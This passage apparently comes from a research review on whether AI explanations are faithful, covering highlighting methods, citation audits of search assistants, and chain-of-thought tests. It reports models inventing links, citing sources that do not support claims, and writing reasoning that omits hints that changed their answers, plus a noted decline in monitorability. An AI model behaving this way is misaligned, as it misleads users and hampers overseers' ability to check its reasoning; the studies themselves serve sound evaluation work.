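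| Gradient, average of the vector | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The first two rows use the same gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in a word's vector. Each gradient is a long list of positive and negative numbers that a method has to turn into one score. If the list were 3 and −4, its length as a vector would be 5 but its average only −0.5, because the numbers partly cancel. The choice between length and average determines whether the method works on BERT. Integrated gradients are similarly sensitive to the neutral input they start from. On one dataset and rule, changing that input lowered BERT's precision from 0.71 to 0.14.

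The test is less conclusive for rules that involve two tokens. Every text in the third step contained both, so a model that looked only at the first one would also have scored 100%. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this shortcut by inserting single tokens into ordinary training texts, where they did not affect the label, but their checks can't rule out that a model used it. Gradient length scored about 0.5 on the LSTM for most of the two-token rules. The method may have missed one of the two tokens, or the LSTM may have relied mainly on one.

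A more serious limit is that the planted causes are artificial, since each is a word or pair of words that fully determines the answer. Real models do learn some shortcuts like this. Earlier studies that Bastings and colleagues cite found that BERT largely ignores the rest of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". But a model may also combine dozens of weak cues, or use something that no highlight can display, such as how many words two sentences share. A method that finds a planted word like "blick" might not help in either case. The results also come from single training runs of two kinds of model.

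### What sufficiency picks up

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, asked whether a good sufficiency score identifies human rationales that are worth training on. They used four models with 110 to 160 million parameters (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) and six datasets. The datasets cover arguments, film reviews, hate speech, sentence pairs, and two tasks in which the model detects whether a sentence contains a certain kind of phrase or name. For each combination of model and dataset, they measured the sufficiency of the human rationales, the effect of attention regularisation, and how well the model could learn to pick out the marked words.

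The researchers expected models to learn more from rationales with better sufficiency, meaning those from which a model can answer, but found no reliable link. Across the six datasets, BERT gained more from attention regularisation where sufficiency was better (a correlation of −0.49), but with so few data points this could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak links or none. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a model learned to recognise the marked words.

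For individual texts, contrary to what Kamp and colleagues expected, BERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo were right more often on the tenth of texts with the highest scores, where the rationale alone was least sufficient, than on the tenth with the lowest. They conclude that the score mainly measures how the unmarked words affect the prediction, and they rename it "contextual impact". In one film review, the marked words "the greatest family-oriented" lead to a more positive prediction than the full sentence does, because the rest of the sentence makes the prediction less positive.

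Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. ERASER computes sufficiency for the label the model chose, but Kamp and colleagues compute it for the correct label:

sufficiency = p(correct label | full text) − p(correct label | rationale only)

In a task with two labels, this score can exceed 0.5 only if the first probability does, which means the model is right. It can fall below −0.5 only if the first probability is under 0.5, which means the model is wrong. Kamp and colleagues report the same thresholds for BERT on the argument data. So the link between high scores and correct answers is at least partly built into the formula, and it is weak evidence about how rationales and their context interact.

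Other results support their reinterpretation better. The same human rationales mostly got positive scores with BERT and negative scores with ModernBERT, so the score can't depend on the rationale alone. Deleting the unmarked words gave similar scores to replacing them with placeholders, at least for BERT and Pythia, so the choice between these methods is less of a concern. Both may still test the model unfairly in the way that Hase and colleagues describe.

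### Attention regularisation on new topics

The same experiments add to the evidence on training with human highlights. In the argument task, a model decides whether a sentence makes an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. The test sentences cover either the same topics as the training data or new ones. The table gives each model's F1 score without highlights and the factor by which attention regularisation multiplied that score, with a 95% interval.

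| Model | Same topics: F1 | Same topics: factor | New topics: F1 | New topics: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.808 | 1.01 (1.00–1.01) | 0.692 | 1.14 (1.10–1.18) |
| Pythia | 0.741 | 0.93 (0.85–0.99) | 0.712 | 0.93 (0.83–1.05) |
| ModernBERT | 0.733 | 1.01 (0.99–1.02) | 0.702 | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| GPT-Neo | 0.677 | 0.99 (0.97–1.01) | 0.674 | 0.97 (0.91–1.01) |

For BERT, highlights raised the score on new topics to about 0.79, close to its score on familiar ones. The other three models did not improve on new topics. The intervals are based on only three runs per model. Kamp and colleagues also report no control with random words, so some of BERT's gain may come from restricting attention itself rather than from which words were highlighted.

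The rest of their results are just as uneven. They split the six datasets into 14 tasks and used four models, giving 56 combinations of task and model. Highlights raised the average score in 27 of them, but the gain was consistent across runs in only about ten of those. The largest gain was for ModernBERT on hate speech, where the score rose 22%, from 0.50 to 0.61. That is still lower than the 0.66 BERT scored without highlights.

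### Asking a language model which words mattered

Gradient methods need access to a model's weights, which the companies behind many large language models do not provide. An alternative is to ask the model which words mattered. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared such prompted highlights with highlights based on attention and gradients. They masked the highlighted words and recorded how often the model changed its answer (the flip rate). For each text, they asked the model for as many words as annotators had marked.

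The test did not work on some models until the researchers fine-tuned them. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B performed close to chance on e-SNLI, and Llama-2 gave the same label to more than 80% of the sentence pairs. Masking every word changed none of their answers, so no highlight could have scored well. On FEVER, masking random words changed 12.2% of Mistral's answers, while masking every word changed 1.7%.

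Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples per task. These are the flip rates on 300 sentence pairs from e-SNLI:

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Words the model named when asked | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| Words with the most attention | 43.7% | 31.3% | 29.7% |
| Words with the largest gradients | 50.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
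| Words that people marked | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| All words | 68.7% | 57.3% | 81.3% |

For two of the three models, the words they named as important mattered less than random words. This is partly because the models didn't always follow instructions. They sometimes listed too few words, or words that were not in the text, so the researchers may have masked fewer words than in the random condition. But a user who asks one of these models for the important words gets the same faulty list.

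Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attention and gradient methods are more faithful than prompting. The best of these methods had a higher flip rate than prompting for all three models on all three datasets, but outside e-SNLI the difference was often small. With Llama-3 on FEVER, the flip rate was 14.0% for the best method and 11.3% for prompting, a difference of eight texts out of 300.

Human highlights did at least as well as every automatic method on e-SNLI, even though the annotators knew nothing about these models. The flip rate measures whether words matter to the model's answer, and a person who understands the task can often guess which words do. A high score therefore doesn't show that a method detected anything about the model's processing.

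A low score can mislead too, because a text often contains other evidence for the same answer. On a set of about 100 medical biographies, masking the human highlights changed 44.0% of Mistral's answers before fine-tuning and 14.2% afterwards. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model had learned to use more cues, so it could still answer from the remaining words.

### Why agreement with people proves little

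Fayyaz and colleagues also measured how well the highlights overlapped with human ones. Gradient methods usually agreed better with people than prompting did, although prompting did clearly better on the biographies for both Llama models. On FEVER, all three fine-tuned models named words that overlapped with human highlights less than random words did. GPT-4 Turbo's prompted highlights agreed best with people on all three datasets, but the researchers published no flip rates for it, so this shows only that its highlights are plausible.

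Agreement can't establish faithfulness, because a model may be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a model has learned to judge film reviews by their punctuation, as in the experiment by Herrewijnen and colleagues. It reads "This film is a delight!" and correctly answers "positive" because of the exclamation mark. Compare two possible highlights:

| Highlight | Overlap with the human highlight, "delight" | Faithful? |
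|---|---|---|
| delight | 1.0 | No |
| ! | 0.0 | Yes |

This model relies on the wrong evidence, so an accurate highlight should look wrong to people. Choosing a highlighting method by how closely it matches people's highlights would therefore favor the method that hides the problem.

The same ambiguity affects one of Fayyaz and colleagues' main findings. As fine-tuning raised the models' accuracy on FEVER, the words with high gradient × input scores more closely matched those people chose, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.97. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may direct a model's attention to the right words. That's plausible, but the overlap is evidence about the model only if we already know the highlighting method is faithful, so we can't also use the overlap to show that it is.

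### Checking a model against its own explanation

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used a test that needs no access to a model's weights. They asked a model to classify a text and, in a separate chat, to list the words whose removal would make the text impossible to classify. They then redacted those words and asked the model to classify the text again in a new chat, where it could answer "unknown". The list passed if the model could no longer classify the text. The new chat matters because a model that can see its earlier explanation might answer "unknown" just to match it.

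If the text is "The film was dull and the acting was dreadful" and the model lists only "dull", it will probably still answer "negative" after that word is removed, so the explanation fails. This is a fair test of whether the model followed the instruction to list every necessary word. But "dull" may well have influenced the original answer, so the list could be correct but incomplete.

Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on four tasks, and the results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. Llama 2 70B listed the right words for a simple question-answering task and for judging whether one text follows from another, but not for film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference for this model. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, did far better on film reviews than the others. Since a user can't tell in advance which combinations work,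 the researchers conclude that people should not generally trust such explanations.

They also asked models to edit a text so that its label would change. One reviewer called a film about Ned Kelly awful and the worst in a long time. Llama 2 70B, told to make as few edits as possible, wrote a new review that calls the film "thrilling" and a "must-see". The model then classified the new review as positive, so the explanation counted as faithful. But almost everything had changed, so a reader can't tell which words led to the model's first classification.

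Madsen and colleagues kept only texts that the model had classified correctly. Otherwise, a model that mistook a positive review for a negative one could seem to pass by leaving it unchanged when asked to make it negative. But this excludes wrong answers, which people especially need to understand. Fayyaz and colleagues included them, and argue that low accuracy probably explains why earlier studies found that faithfulness depended so much on the model and the task.

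### Can a model know its own reasons?

The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, and current models follow instructions much better. But some objections to self-explanations don't depend on how capable the model is. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes behind their answers, so their explanations are just more generated text. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer being explained, and a model may give whatever reasons the user is likely to approve of.

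Madsen and colleagues' test uses separate chats, which keeps the explanation from influencing the first answer. The model then has to reconstruct its reasons in the second chat. They think this could work in principle, since the same weights produce the answer and the explanation. They add that the model may not need self-knowledge, because if it imitates people well enough both when it answers and when it explains, its explanations will match its answers. That would also explain the high flip rates of human highlights.

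*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers the best evidence that self-explanations contain real information. In its experiments, other language models predicted how a model would behave, with and without that model's explanations. The explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, which is the proportion corrected when accuracy rises from, for example, 70% to 80%.

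That is a substantial improvement, but it leaves most of the wrong predictions uncorrected. The explanations were also free text, so the result may not carry over to lists of important words. An explanation can also help predict a model's answers without describing how the model reached them. Suppose a classifier identifies surgeons by gender words, but its explanation cites surgical terms. The explanation would still predict most of the answers, because the two usually appear together, but it would fail on the biographies where they don't, which are the ones where the bias matters. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more helpful explanations, but proprietary models showed no clear trend, so size alone may not solve the problem.

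### One quality or several

Researchers call most of these scores faithfulness, but the scores rank methods differently. LIME usually had the best comprehensiveness in ERASER, while gradient length was better at finding planted tokens in BERT. The results can also depend on how researchers disturb the model. Fayyaz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yin and colleagues in which removing words and adding noise to the model's internal representations led to quite different sets of "faithful" words.

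Some researchers conclude that the tests are unsuitable. *From Plausible to Actionable* rejects the existing tests for self-explanations because their assumptions do not hold for large language models. Fayyaz and colleagues say that tests developed for BERT are inadequate for these models, though they still use one after fine-tuning. According to Madsen and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank raise a related objection that such tests only show whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other.

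Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees is a partial reply. Madsen and colleagues accept this view. Their test can only pass or fail a single explanation, but they report the share of explanations that pass, which gives a degree of faithfulness for the model as a whole.

Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree addresses the complaint that no method is perfect, but it doesn't help when two tests rank the same methods differently, because comparing degrees requires a single scale. Sun argues that no one metric is enough for every task, and gives a fact-checking example of something that a score for each word can't express. The name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence, and the match supports the answer. A highlight can mark both names, and a deletion test might confirm that both matter, but neither would show that the model compared them.

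The choice of test should depend on what someone wants to learn from the highlight. A developer who suspects that a BERT classifier relies on one or two telltale words has good reason to use the length of the gradient, because Bastings and colleagues tested almost exactly that case. Their results are much less useful to a lawyer who wants to know whether a language model used every clause in a contract.

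## Citations and written reasoning from large language models

A lawyer who asks a current language model about a contract will probably get an answer with quotations, links to web pages or a passage of written reasoning rather than a list of highlighted words. Like highlights, these give the reader grounds for the answer, so they raise the same doubt about whether the model used those grounds.

A citation can also fail in more basic ways. The source may not exist, or it may not support the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates several of the possibilities with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The table expands that example. In every row, the model answers "Berlin" and adds a citation.

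| What the model did | Source exists | Source supports the claim | Model used the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a page that names Berlin as the capital, and cited it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remembered the answer, then cited the same page because it agrees | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remembered the answer, then cited a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin" | Yes | No | No |
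| Inferred the answer from a page about government offices in Berlin, and cited it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remembered the answer and invented a link | No | No | No |

A reader can't tell the first two rows apart, because the answer and the citation are the same in both. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that the source should suit the reader's purpose, which matters in medicine. A real page can support a claim about a drug but rest on an old study of a different group of patients.

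### Links to pages that never existed

Existence is the easiest property to check, because a program can simply open the link. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, did this for ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When a link was dead, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed. If not, they counted the link as invented. These are five of the ten systems:

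| System | Links tested | Dead | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The true rates of invention could be lower than Rao and colleagues report, even though they describe their rates as lower bounds. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as invented.

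A deep research agent searches in many steps and then writes a long report. Gemini's agent gave 113 links per question, and 13.3% of its links, or about 15 per report, led to pages that probably never existed. Rao and colleagues conclude that such agents invent links more often than models that run a single search (10.7% against 4.8%). However, Gemini supplied 73% of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight single-search models, so the agents' higher overall rate mostly reflects Gemini's results.

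Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in its answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool could not classify about a fifth of GPT-5.1's links, partly because some websites block automated visits or require payment. And when a model replaces a dead link with a live one, the new page may have nothing to do with the claim.

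Checking links does not help verify citations to printed sources. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, researchers could fully verify about 62% of one GPT-5.0 setup's journal article citations, but only 36% of its book citations.

### Finding the right article

A working link can still lead to the wrong page. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar tested this in February 2025 for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the *Columbia Journalism Review*. They chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. The excerpts were easy to trace, since a Google search returned the original article within the first three results.

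The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. ChatGPT identified the wrong article 134 times out of 200. It never declined to answer, and it expressed doubt in only 15 responses.

These are poor results, but they don't mean that 60% of the citations in ordinary answers are wrong. Someone using a search tool normally asks a question and gets a source along with the answer, whereas these tools were given a passage and had to identify its source. Some of the publishers had also blocked the tools from reading their sites, so the best response was sometimes to say that the source couldn't be found. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar were also concerned about credit to publishers, and they criticise links to copies of an article on Yahoo News, although a copy would support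 a claim just as well as the original. They ran each query only once, and all eight tools have probably changed a lot since.

### Checking claims against their sources

To test whether sources support an answer, researchers usually split the answer into separate claims and compare each one with the pages it cites. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built a program called SourceCheckup to do this. They used it to evaluate seven models on 800 medical questions, checking 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by their sources. They report that independent assessments by doctors agreed with these results.

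A newer and larger audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), covers the generated summaries above some Google search results. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, and 13.7% produced an overview. They extracted 98,020 claims from these overviews. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims, and the researchers could not find another 7.0% in the text they had collected.

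| System | Claims without support | Answers with at least one such claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search, on medical questions (Wu and colleagues) | About 30% | Nearly half |
| Google AI Overviews, on trending searches (Xu and colleagues) | 11.0% | 58.1% |

Google's system looks better by the first measure and worse by the second. A longer answer has more chances to include a mistake, so the second measure depends heavily on length. The audits also used different questions and methods, and systems improved in the year between them, so the table can't show which system cites better.

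The overviews average about 13 claims each. If the 11% of claims that were unsupported were spread randomly, only about 22% of overviews would have none (0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22). In fact 41.9% had none, so the unsupported claims must be concentrated in certain overviews. One likely reason is that the researchers could not collect all of the cited pages. Their program often missed Reddit threads, forum posts and YouTube videos, and every claim that relied on a missed page would appear unsupported. The researchers' university, WashU (2026), therefore calls the 11% an upper limit in its summary of the study. The 4.1% is more reliable, though some of those pages, such as weather forecasts, may have changed before the program read them.

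Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an overview's sources had little to do with whether they supported its claims. The cited websites were, on average, more credible than the ordinary results on the same page, but trusting only overviews that cite reputable websites wouldn't help readers much in avoiding unsupported claims.

Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things as errors. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) mentions "citation hallucination" rates of 11% to 57% across commercial models, while Rao and colleagues found rates of 3% to 13% for invented links. *Cited but Not Verified* proposes checking separately whether the link works, whether the page is on topic and whether its facts agree with the claim.

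### Why an audit of support can't show use

These auditors compare a claim with the cited page, but they don't observe how the model arrived at the claim. Suppose a model writes that an adult human has 206 bones and cites an anatomy website that gives the same number. The citation passes the audit whether the model got the number from that website or from its training.

A list of citations is an incomplete record of what the model read, so a page could shape an answer without being cited. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points to research by Strauss and colleagues that distinguishes the pages a model apparently visited from the pages it cited.

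Whether a model used the source it cites may not matter to someone who only wants to know if a claim is true, since they can check the source themselves. But Wallat and colleagues argue that sources in law and medicine can be so complex that checking them takes expertise, and readers may then trust an answer because they think the model worked from the source. It also matters to the people who run a system. If a hospital corrects a dose in its guidelines, a model that reads the guidelines will give the new dose, but one that answers from memory and then looks for a citation may keep giving the old one.

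### Citing a document because it contains the right words

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced it. They call it "post-rationalisation" when a model already has an answer and then searches for a document to match.

Changing a fact in a document doesn't fully settle whether the document influenced the model's answer. If "Berlin" is changed to "Bonn" and the model still answers "Berlin", it may have used the original document and relied on its memory only when the altered version seemed wrong.

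Wallat and colleagues used another test. If the answer stays the same, irrelevant text should not change which documents the model cites. They tried this with Command R+, a model whose developer trained it to answer from documents and cite them:

1. The model answered questions from real users, with five Wikipedia passages to work from each time.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
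3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage among its documents.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited that passage for the phrase.

The words "Emperor penguin" at the end of a passage are not evidence that the emperor penguin is the biggest penguin. A model that cites documents for their content should ignore those words, but one that looks for matching words may be influenced by them.

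| Passage to which the researchers added the phrase | Cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages cover only the cases in which the new answer repeated the original phrase, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

The experiment is good evidence that a few matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often the model cited a passage that researchers had doctored to attract a citation, not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

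The low figure for random passages also suggests that the model did more than match words, since it was much more likely to cite a passage that was already on the right topic. A passage about large penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" looks a little like support, so some of these citations may be careless readings rather than attempts to justify a remembered answer.

Command R+ predicts which documents to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes it again with them. This order also makes it easy to add citations to an answer that is already written. But the passages are in the model's input throughout, so they may still have shaped the answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that testing one model isn't enough to support general conclusions.

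### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning, such as a chain of thought, is the free-text counterpart of a highlight. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that the structure and apparent logic of such reasoning can make false statements more believable.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard way to check whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

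"Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (Turpin et al., 2023) tested cues that biased models toward particular answers, such as worked examples in which the right option was always "(A)", or a remark from the user suggesting an answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible reasons for the wrong options and hardly ever mentioned the cues.

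Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models, which write a chain of thought by default, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The main measure is:

mention rate = answers that follow the hint and whose reasoning mentions it / answers that follow the hint

When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning models mentioned hints more often than the models of 2023 did, but they still left them out most of the time.

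The test works because the researcher knows one cause of the answer in advance, as with the planted tokens that Bastings and colleagues used to test highlights. It shows that the reasoning omitted this cause, but the rest of the reasoning may still have affected the answer. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites Zaman and Srivastava for the point that an answer can depend on reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, a model might take a suggestion from the hint, work through an argument for it, and give a different answer if the argument fails.

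### When a judge explains its verdict

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the output of other models, and these judges often explain their verdicts. In *Faithful or Fabricated*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) adapted the hint experiment to test these judges. A judge compares two summaries of the same document, one written by a language model and one made by older software that picks out sentences from the document. The summaries stay the same, but their labels change. The judge may see no labels, the true labels, swapped labels, swapped labels followed by the true ones, or an impressive badge that carries no information.

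The researchers measured how often the verdict moved towards the label and, when the verdict stayed the same, how much the explanation changed. Suppose a judge prefers the first summary both times, but praises its fluency when it is labelled as written by a language model and its closeness to the source when the label is reversed. The text is identical, so the label must have influenced the explanation, unless the judge's explanations vary that much between runs anyway.

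Using a set of 1,000 summaries, Tapwal and colleagues report that labels and badges substantially influenced the judges' explanations. This is worrying for anyone who reads a judge's reasons to decide whether to accept its verdict. Still, a stable explanation is not necessarily faithful. If a judge's explanations always cited accuracy but its verdicts favoured longer summaries, the explanations would be perfectly stable but unfaithful. A judge that cited a label as a reason for its verdict would do badly on this test, although its explanation would be more faithful if the label had in fact influenced the verdict.

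They also tried making the judge write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, before stating a preference. The judge then had to score the summaries using only these notes, which it could not edit. They found this made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to labels. The method has the same weakness as the models that select evidence first, since a judge could form a preference early and write notes to suit it.

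### Tasks that a model can't do without writing

People who want to monitor models through their reasoning respond to the hint experiments by arguing that a model can use a hint without writing anything down, because it only has to read "the answer is B" and choose B. But if a model can't do a long calculation without intermediate steps, it has to write those steps, and an observer can read them. On this view, reasoning may be poor evidence about simple influences but useful evidence about difficult tasks.

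Resck and colleagues provide some support for this. They gave four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages. Some questions tested knowledge of subjects such as medicine and world religions, while others required mathematics or logic. After a model wrote its reasoning, the researchers damaged it in one of several ways, such as replacing a single word with its opposite, and recorded the effect on the answer. If the model depended on its reasoning, the damage should affect the answer.

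They expected models to depend more on their reasoning when they couldn't remember the answer. English has vastly more training text than Yoruba, so a model should know more facts in English. The table counts how often the one-word change altered the answer in only one of the two languages, for questions with a valid answer in both:

| Questions | Answer changed only in English | Answer changed only in Yoruba |
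|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 9 | 80 |
| Mathematics and logic | 40 | 73 |

For knowledge questions, the change had an effect in Yoruba about nine times as often as in English. For mathematics and logic, the difference was less than twofold. This fits the idea that a model can skip its reasoning when it remembers a fact, but needs it in any language when it has to work something out. Across all the knowledge questions, the researchers found that models relied on their reasoning for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba.

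The tests did not all agree. When the researchers kept only the first third of the reasoning, the models' reliance on it for knowledge questions did not rise significantly in languages with less training text. Only 35% of the models' responses in Yoruba were valid, compared with 97% in English, so the Yoruba results come from a small part of the data. Low confidence may also make a model's answer easier to change, whatever the cause. The researchers found that confidence explained part of the difference between languages, but not the gap between the two kinds of question.

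A model that relies on its written reasoning could still leave out a hint that influenced its answer. The experiment shows that the written steps affect the answer, but not that they include everything that affected it. The reply also depends on the assumption that the steps mean what they appear to mean.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) tested that assumption with very small models that wrote a rationale followed by a claim in an artificial task. With ordinary training, a model got every claim right, but a simple classifier could rarely predict the claim from the model's internal representation of the rationale. The model had evidently found the answer in the input without using its rationale.

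The researchers then added a training penalty that forced the rationale's representation to carry the information, which made the claim depend more on the rationale. When they replaced the rationale's early representation with one from another example, the claim changed to match in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% under ordinary training.

But the same training failed to produce a readable explanation in a task about computer code. The classifier could recover the correct information 98.6% of the time, but the text, though fluent, described unrelated algorithms. The penalty encouraged useful internal representations rather than accurate sentences, so the failure may be due to the method and not typical of language models. Still, it shows that a model's reasoning can carry the right information in a form people can't read. Anyone relying on the reasoning therefore has to check the words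 as well as their effect on the answer.

The reply may also apply to fewer tasks as models improve, because a stronger model can do more without writing anything down. A good result for one model may not hold for the next. In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI stated that monitorability had decreased, meaning that an observer was less able to detect the model's behaviour from evidence such as its reasoning.

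## Whether highlights help people judge a model's answers

A highlight may help a reader check a model's answer against the text even if it doesn't show how the model reached that answer. Some researchers ask which highlights readers prefer. Others measure how long readers take to decide, or how often they accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A highlight can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For readers who use highlights to catch mistakes, the most important measure is how often they reject wrong answers.

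### What readers prefer

*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compared the highlights of two film-review classifiers. Both weighted every sentence and based their prediction on the weighted sentences. One learned the weights from human rationales collected by Zaidan and colleagues, and the other from the labels alone. Crowdworkers saw a review's label and two copies of the review, each with a different classifier's three top-weighted sentences highlighted. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label.

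People preferred the classifier trained on human rationales for 43.5% of the 166 reviews and the one trained on labels for 20.5%, and called the two equal for the rest. One negative review illustrates why. The classifier trained on labels put most weight on a plot summary about three men dealing drugs, while the one trained on rationales selected a sentence saying that the jokes' "payoffs nearly all fall flat".

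This is good evidence that training on human rationales makes highlights more plausible. It is weak evidence that the highlights help people judge an answer, because the workers already knew the label and saw only reviews that both classifiers had got right. On reviews that both got wrong, Strout and colleagues noticed that the rationale-trained classifier tended to highlight support for its wrong label, while the other classifier more often highlighted support for the right one. They call this inconclusive, and judging by the published accuracies, there were only about nine such reviews. But if the pattern holds, the highlights that people liked less would be better for spotting mistakes.

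Raters also sometimes prefer explanations that add no information. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) asked raters to choose between explanations from a carefully collected dataset and ones written for the study, which merely turned a common-sense question into a statement with the right answer inserted. Raters preferred the dataset's explanation in 73 of 100 cases and the restatement in nine.

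### Asking a model to highlight its own evidence

*HoT*, by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, presents Highlighted Chain of Thought, a way to get a large language model to mark its evidence without retraining. The prompt contains eight worked examples, followed by the new question and an instruction. The model first rewrites the question with numbered tags around the key facts. It then writes its reasoning and answer, with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can see that a green number in the answer comes from the green number in the question.

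The researchers tagged 15 examples by hand, treating a phrase as a key fact if the question couldn't be answered without it. GPT-4o then used these to tag eight examples for each dataset. For comparison, the models also answered from the same examples without tags, using an ordinary chain of thought. The models were GPT-4o and two versions each of Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024.

| Task group | Datasets | Average gain in accuracy (points) |
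|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2.61 |
| Question answering and reading | 5 | 2.58 |
| Logical reasoning | 5 | 2.53 |
| Hard or long questions | 5 | 2.03 |
| Puzzles and mathematics with unusual conditions | 3 | 11.38 as published, about 9.0 when recalculated |

The last figure contains an arithmetic mistake. Without highlights, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 65.00, 41.12 and 44.00 on the three datasets, which averages 50.04, but the paper gives 40.50. Its gain is therefore 9.04 points and not 18.58. The average gain over the four models tested on these datasets becomes:

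(11.44 + 9.04 + 7.38 + 8.12) / 4 = 9.0

That is still much larger than the other gains, plausibly because these questions change one detail of a familiar problem. In one, the model must work out how many pairs of lions there will be after 13 months if the first pair is permanently infertile. A model may treat this as the usual puzzle about breeding pairs and start multiplying. Having to mark the key facts should make it less likely to miss "permanently infertile". The datasets are small, though. The published percentages fit sets of 80, 34 and 50 questions, so a gain of 8.8 points on the 34-question set is only three more right answers.

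The method also needs a capable model. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes tagged its own calculations or copied the worked examples, and it did slightly worse on average with highlights than without.

### Repeating the question or marking it

A model that follows this prompt also writes the question out a second time, and repetition alone can improve answers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested the parts separately on six datasets with four models. These are the averages of their published scores:

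| What the model wrote | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 81.5% |
| Repeated question, no tags | 83.2% |
| Repeated question, tags in the question only | 83.2% |
| Repeated question, tags in the answer only | 83.3% |
| Repeated question, tags in both | 85.6% |

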